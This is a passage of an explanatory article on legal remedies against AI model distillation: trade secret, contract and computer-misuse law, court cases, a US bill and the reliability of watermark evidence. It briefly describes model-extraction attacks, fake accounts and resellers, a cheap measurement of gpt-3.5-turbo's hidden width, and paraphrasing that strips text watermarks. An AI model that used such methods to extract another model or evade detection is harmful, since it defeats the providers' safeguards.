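A patent can protect a new training method, but the owner has to publish how it works. In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), a federal appeals court held that merely applying standard machine learning to a new kind of data is not patentable. An advantage of patents is that the owner doesn't have to prove copying, because independent invention is no defence. But a US patent generally does not cover training done in China.

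### Can a paid service reveal a trade secret?

A trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect and that is valuable because competitors do not know it and cannot readily find it out. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an article by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, concludes that the weights of a leading commercial model comfortably meet this definition.

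Distillation is harder to bring under this protection, because US law expressly permits reverse engineering. A company that pays for a service and studies its answers resembles one that buys a rival's engine and takes it apart. The provider can reply that it never sold the model, but kept it on its own computers and made customers promise not to train competing models on the answers. According to the article, it is unsettled whether breaking that promise makes reverse engineering improper.

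The EU's Trade Secrets Directive allows people to study a product that is publicly available, or one they lawfully possess if no valid duty limits what they may learn from it. An AI service doesn't clearly fit either description, because customers use the model without possessing it.

The closest American precedent is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The appeals court held that taking so many could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. Beck Reed Riden thinks a court could easily apply this reasoning to distillation. But the quotes came directly from Compulife's secret database, while a chatbot's answers are not pieces of its weights. Compulife also expected people to look up quotes by hand, while AI companies sell API access so that software can send queries in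 bulk.

The owner also has to say what the secret is. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* warns that courts increasingly want a specific description and are unlikely to accept "whatever the model has learned". A hidden reasoning trace is a better candidate, because the provider deliberately withholds it and can point to the exact text. Researchers measured the hidden width of gpt-3.5-turbo for a few hundred dollars, which makes it a weaker candidate.

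### Are the terms of use enforceable?

Contract law seems to address distillation most directly. Pan and colleagues quote terms from OpenAI and Anthropic that forbid customers from using their services to develop competing models, and a Llama 2 licence that forbade using the model's answers to improve any other large language model.

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that courts would enforce these restrictions. They noted that model developers had suspended some accounts but had never sought damages or a court order. In their view, the terms discourage honest research, restrict competition and give companies something close to copyright in material that copyright does not protect. They expect courts to be even less willing to enforce bans on competing than bans on harmful uses. They also see some hypocrisy in companies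 that train on the public's data but forbid others to train on the companies' data.

The copyright argument has legal force because federal copyright law can override contracts that interfere with it, a doctrine called pre-emption. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed X's contract claims against Bright Data, a company that had collected public posts, partly on this ground. But in 2022 another judge in the same district found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's terms by collecting public profiles. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) warns AI developers that websites may be able to sue them for breach of contract even if training on the sites' text is fair use. If that is right, the same principle would help AI developers bring contract claims against distillers.

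Henderson and Lemley concede that without enforceable terms, companies would have fewer ways to stop harmful misuse. They would rather have legislators decide which uses to forbid. Providers can also treat the ban on training and the fake accounts as separate issues. A court might refuse to enforce the ban but still hold a customer responsible for lying about their identity and location.

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. SenseTime, which according to Anthropic bought transcripts of Claude's answers, may never have accepted Anthropic's terms. The same is true of a start-up that downloads an open model without knowing that its developer distilled it from Claude. Trade secret law can apply to later users, but only if they knew or had reason to know that someone had obtained the secret improperly.

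### Computer misuse

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who access a computer without authorisation, so it clearly applies to a hacker who copies weights from a private server. Someone who distils a model, however, may have permission to use the service and then misuse its answers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not violated the Act by searching a database in return for a bribe, because he was entitled to use it.

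A provider has a better case against someone it has already banned. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. The ruling could apply to laboratories that return through resellers after a ban, if the provider can prove who was behind the new accounts. However, the Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, considers the Act and trade secret law probably inadequate against coordinated, state-backed extraction.

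### What has reached the courts

As of early December 2026, no provider appears to have sued another developer over distillation. Beck Reed Riden knew of no published decision directly on the subject when it examined the question in the spring.

The main criminal case is about stolen documents rather than a stolen model. On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he stole thousands of pages of confidential information for the benefit of China. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the documents were about AI chip technology. The prosecution did not need an ownership test, because it could show the jury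 documents that Ding had taken.

Proving that a competitor used stolen information is much harder. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI after eight employees left to join it in 2025, alleging that two of them had taken source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because it described the employees' conduct but did not allege that OpenAI received the code or put it into its systems. xAI had also weakened its case by obtaining an order that kept one of the two, Xuechen Li, from working at OpenAI, which left OpenAI no opportunity to use anything he brought. The judge dismissed the amended complaint in June, and MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) reports that xAI appealed.

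Distillation did come up in *Musk v. Altman*, a separate dispute about OpenAI's charitable origins. Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said that using other companies' AI to validate a model was standard practice. Validation would be an obvious defence in a distillation case, and the accused company's internal records may be the only evidence of whether it also trained on the other model's answers.

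In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court went further in protecting a model itself. It ruled for the video app Douyin against the company behind a rival photo app, treating the structure and parameters of Douyin's model for turning photographs into cartoons as a business interest protected by unfair-competition law. The decision supports owners whose models someone has copied directly, but it does not settle whether a company may train on another model's answers.

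### Government measures

The US government has relied on administrative action rather than lawsuits. On 23 April 2026 the White House science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum promises to share information with AI companies, develop defences with them and "explore a range of measures" against foreign distillers. It imposes no penalties. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* calls for specific ways of holding distillers accountable and for further policy on their access to advanced chips.

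A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, would go further. It would give the government 180 days to identify foreign distillers and the resellers who supply them with accounts. Officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations, and the president could freeze their American assets.

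As introduced, the bill defines a model extraction attack as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation to build or improve another model, if the querying meets any one of three conditions:

- It gets around access controls.
- It uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials.
- It violates terms that specifically prohibit training on the model's outputs.

The Center for Data Innovation objects that this relies too heavily on terms of service. The bill counts any foreign person, wherever they live, who carries out such an attack as an "entity of concern". Read literally, this includes a European student who openly trains a small model on Claude's answers in breach of the terms. The bill would therefore let companies decide much of what counts as an attack, whereas Henderson and Lemley wanted legislators to decide this.

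The government could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume and pattern, their focus on particular skills, coordination between accounts, or timing that matches another model's development. Anthropic has published essentially this kind of evidence. The bill does not require a test showing that the suspect model learned from the answers, so a company could be sanctioned on evidence that would leave a court unsure what the company had copied.

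The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the bill in April, but Congress had not passed it by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still calling for its passage. In October, members of both parties proposed another bill, which would develop federal guidance on distillation attacks (CyberScoop, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation. Zhipu was already on the list for other reasons. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China recommended imposing costs on "illicit extraction".

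Antitrust law has also slowed the companies' cooperation, because it limits what competitors can share and they are unsure how much they may tell one another about suspicious accounts. The Just Security article recommends that the authorities declare narrow exchanges of information about distillation lawful, as they did for cybersecurity information in 2014.

### What would a judge make of a p-value?

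No reported American decision seems to have relied on a watermark, a fingerprint or any other test for a copied model. Courts have used simpler evidence of copying, some of which resembles these tests. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), the judge let the case proceed because Autodesk alleged that ZWCAD's software had the same bugs as its own. A trigger set provides similar evidence, except that the model's owner plants the quirks deliberately.

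In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), an expert testified that a start-up could not have developed its self-driving technology independently in the ten weeks since its founder had left WeRide. The start-up had also mounted its radar where WeRide's code needed it, while most competitors mounted theirs elsewhere. The judge granted a preliminary injunction without a direct comparison of the code. Fast development is weaker evidence of copying in an industry where everyone improves quickly. In the dispute over Kimi K3, the short interval after Fable's release even helps the accused.

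To have expert evidence about an ownership test admitted under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party must show the judge that the expert probably used a reliable method and applied it reliably. Judges commonly consider five factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993): whether the method can be tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, what standards govern its use, and whether experts in the field accept it.

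Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, applied these factors to three watermarks for machine-written text. None met more than two. The detectors missed 70–83% of the marked texts even before anyone altered them, and paraphrasing removed the mark from at least 98% of the samples in which it had been detectable. False alarms matter more to someone accused of copying, because misses would mostly let guilty people go. Two of the methods produced no false alarms in 237 samples, which is still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 1.6%. The study used small samples and tested individual texts, so its figures do not apply to tests that pool a million tokens from a suspect model.

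A tiny p-value is no substitute for a measured error rate, because the calculation leaves out faulty software, leaked secrets and accusers who rig the evidence. Suppose an expert reports a p-value of one in a billion, and an independent laboratory has tried the method on 300 unrelated models without a false alarm. The laboratory's tests show only that the error rate is probably below about 1%. If nobody outside the developer's team has tested the method, the court lacks even that assurance.

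If a test's error rate is missing, a judge could bar the evidence or admit it and let the other side attack it, because the *Daubert* factors are a guide rather than a checklist. Judges have good reason to be cautious. Tamim and Khan note that American courts accepted bite-mark and hair comparisons for decades, which led to wrongful convictions, before scientific reviews found that the methods lacked adequate validation.

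A newer test by Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, is designed to detect distillation. They train some comparison models on a teacher's reasoning traces and others only on reference answers, then check which group the suspect resembles in how well it predicts the teacher's traces. In a preliminary study with one teacher and one type of student, the test detected every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02. At that level, about one in 50 independent models would be flagged by chance. Such a result might support other evidence in a civil case, where the owner usually need only show that copying is more likely than not. It would be a poor basis for a criminal conviction, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

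Training records would usually be more conclusive than such a test. In an American lawsuit, the judge can order the accused to disclose them and can limit access to outside experts. The law firm Beck Reed Riden advises owners to demand early that the accused preserve its records. If the accused is a Chinese laboratory, even a court order may produce few records, because China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts without government approval.
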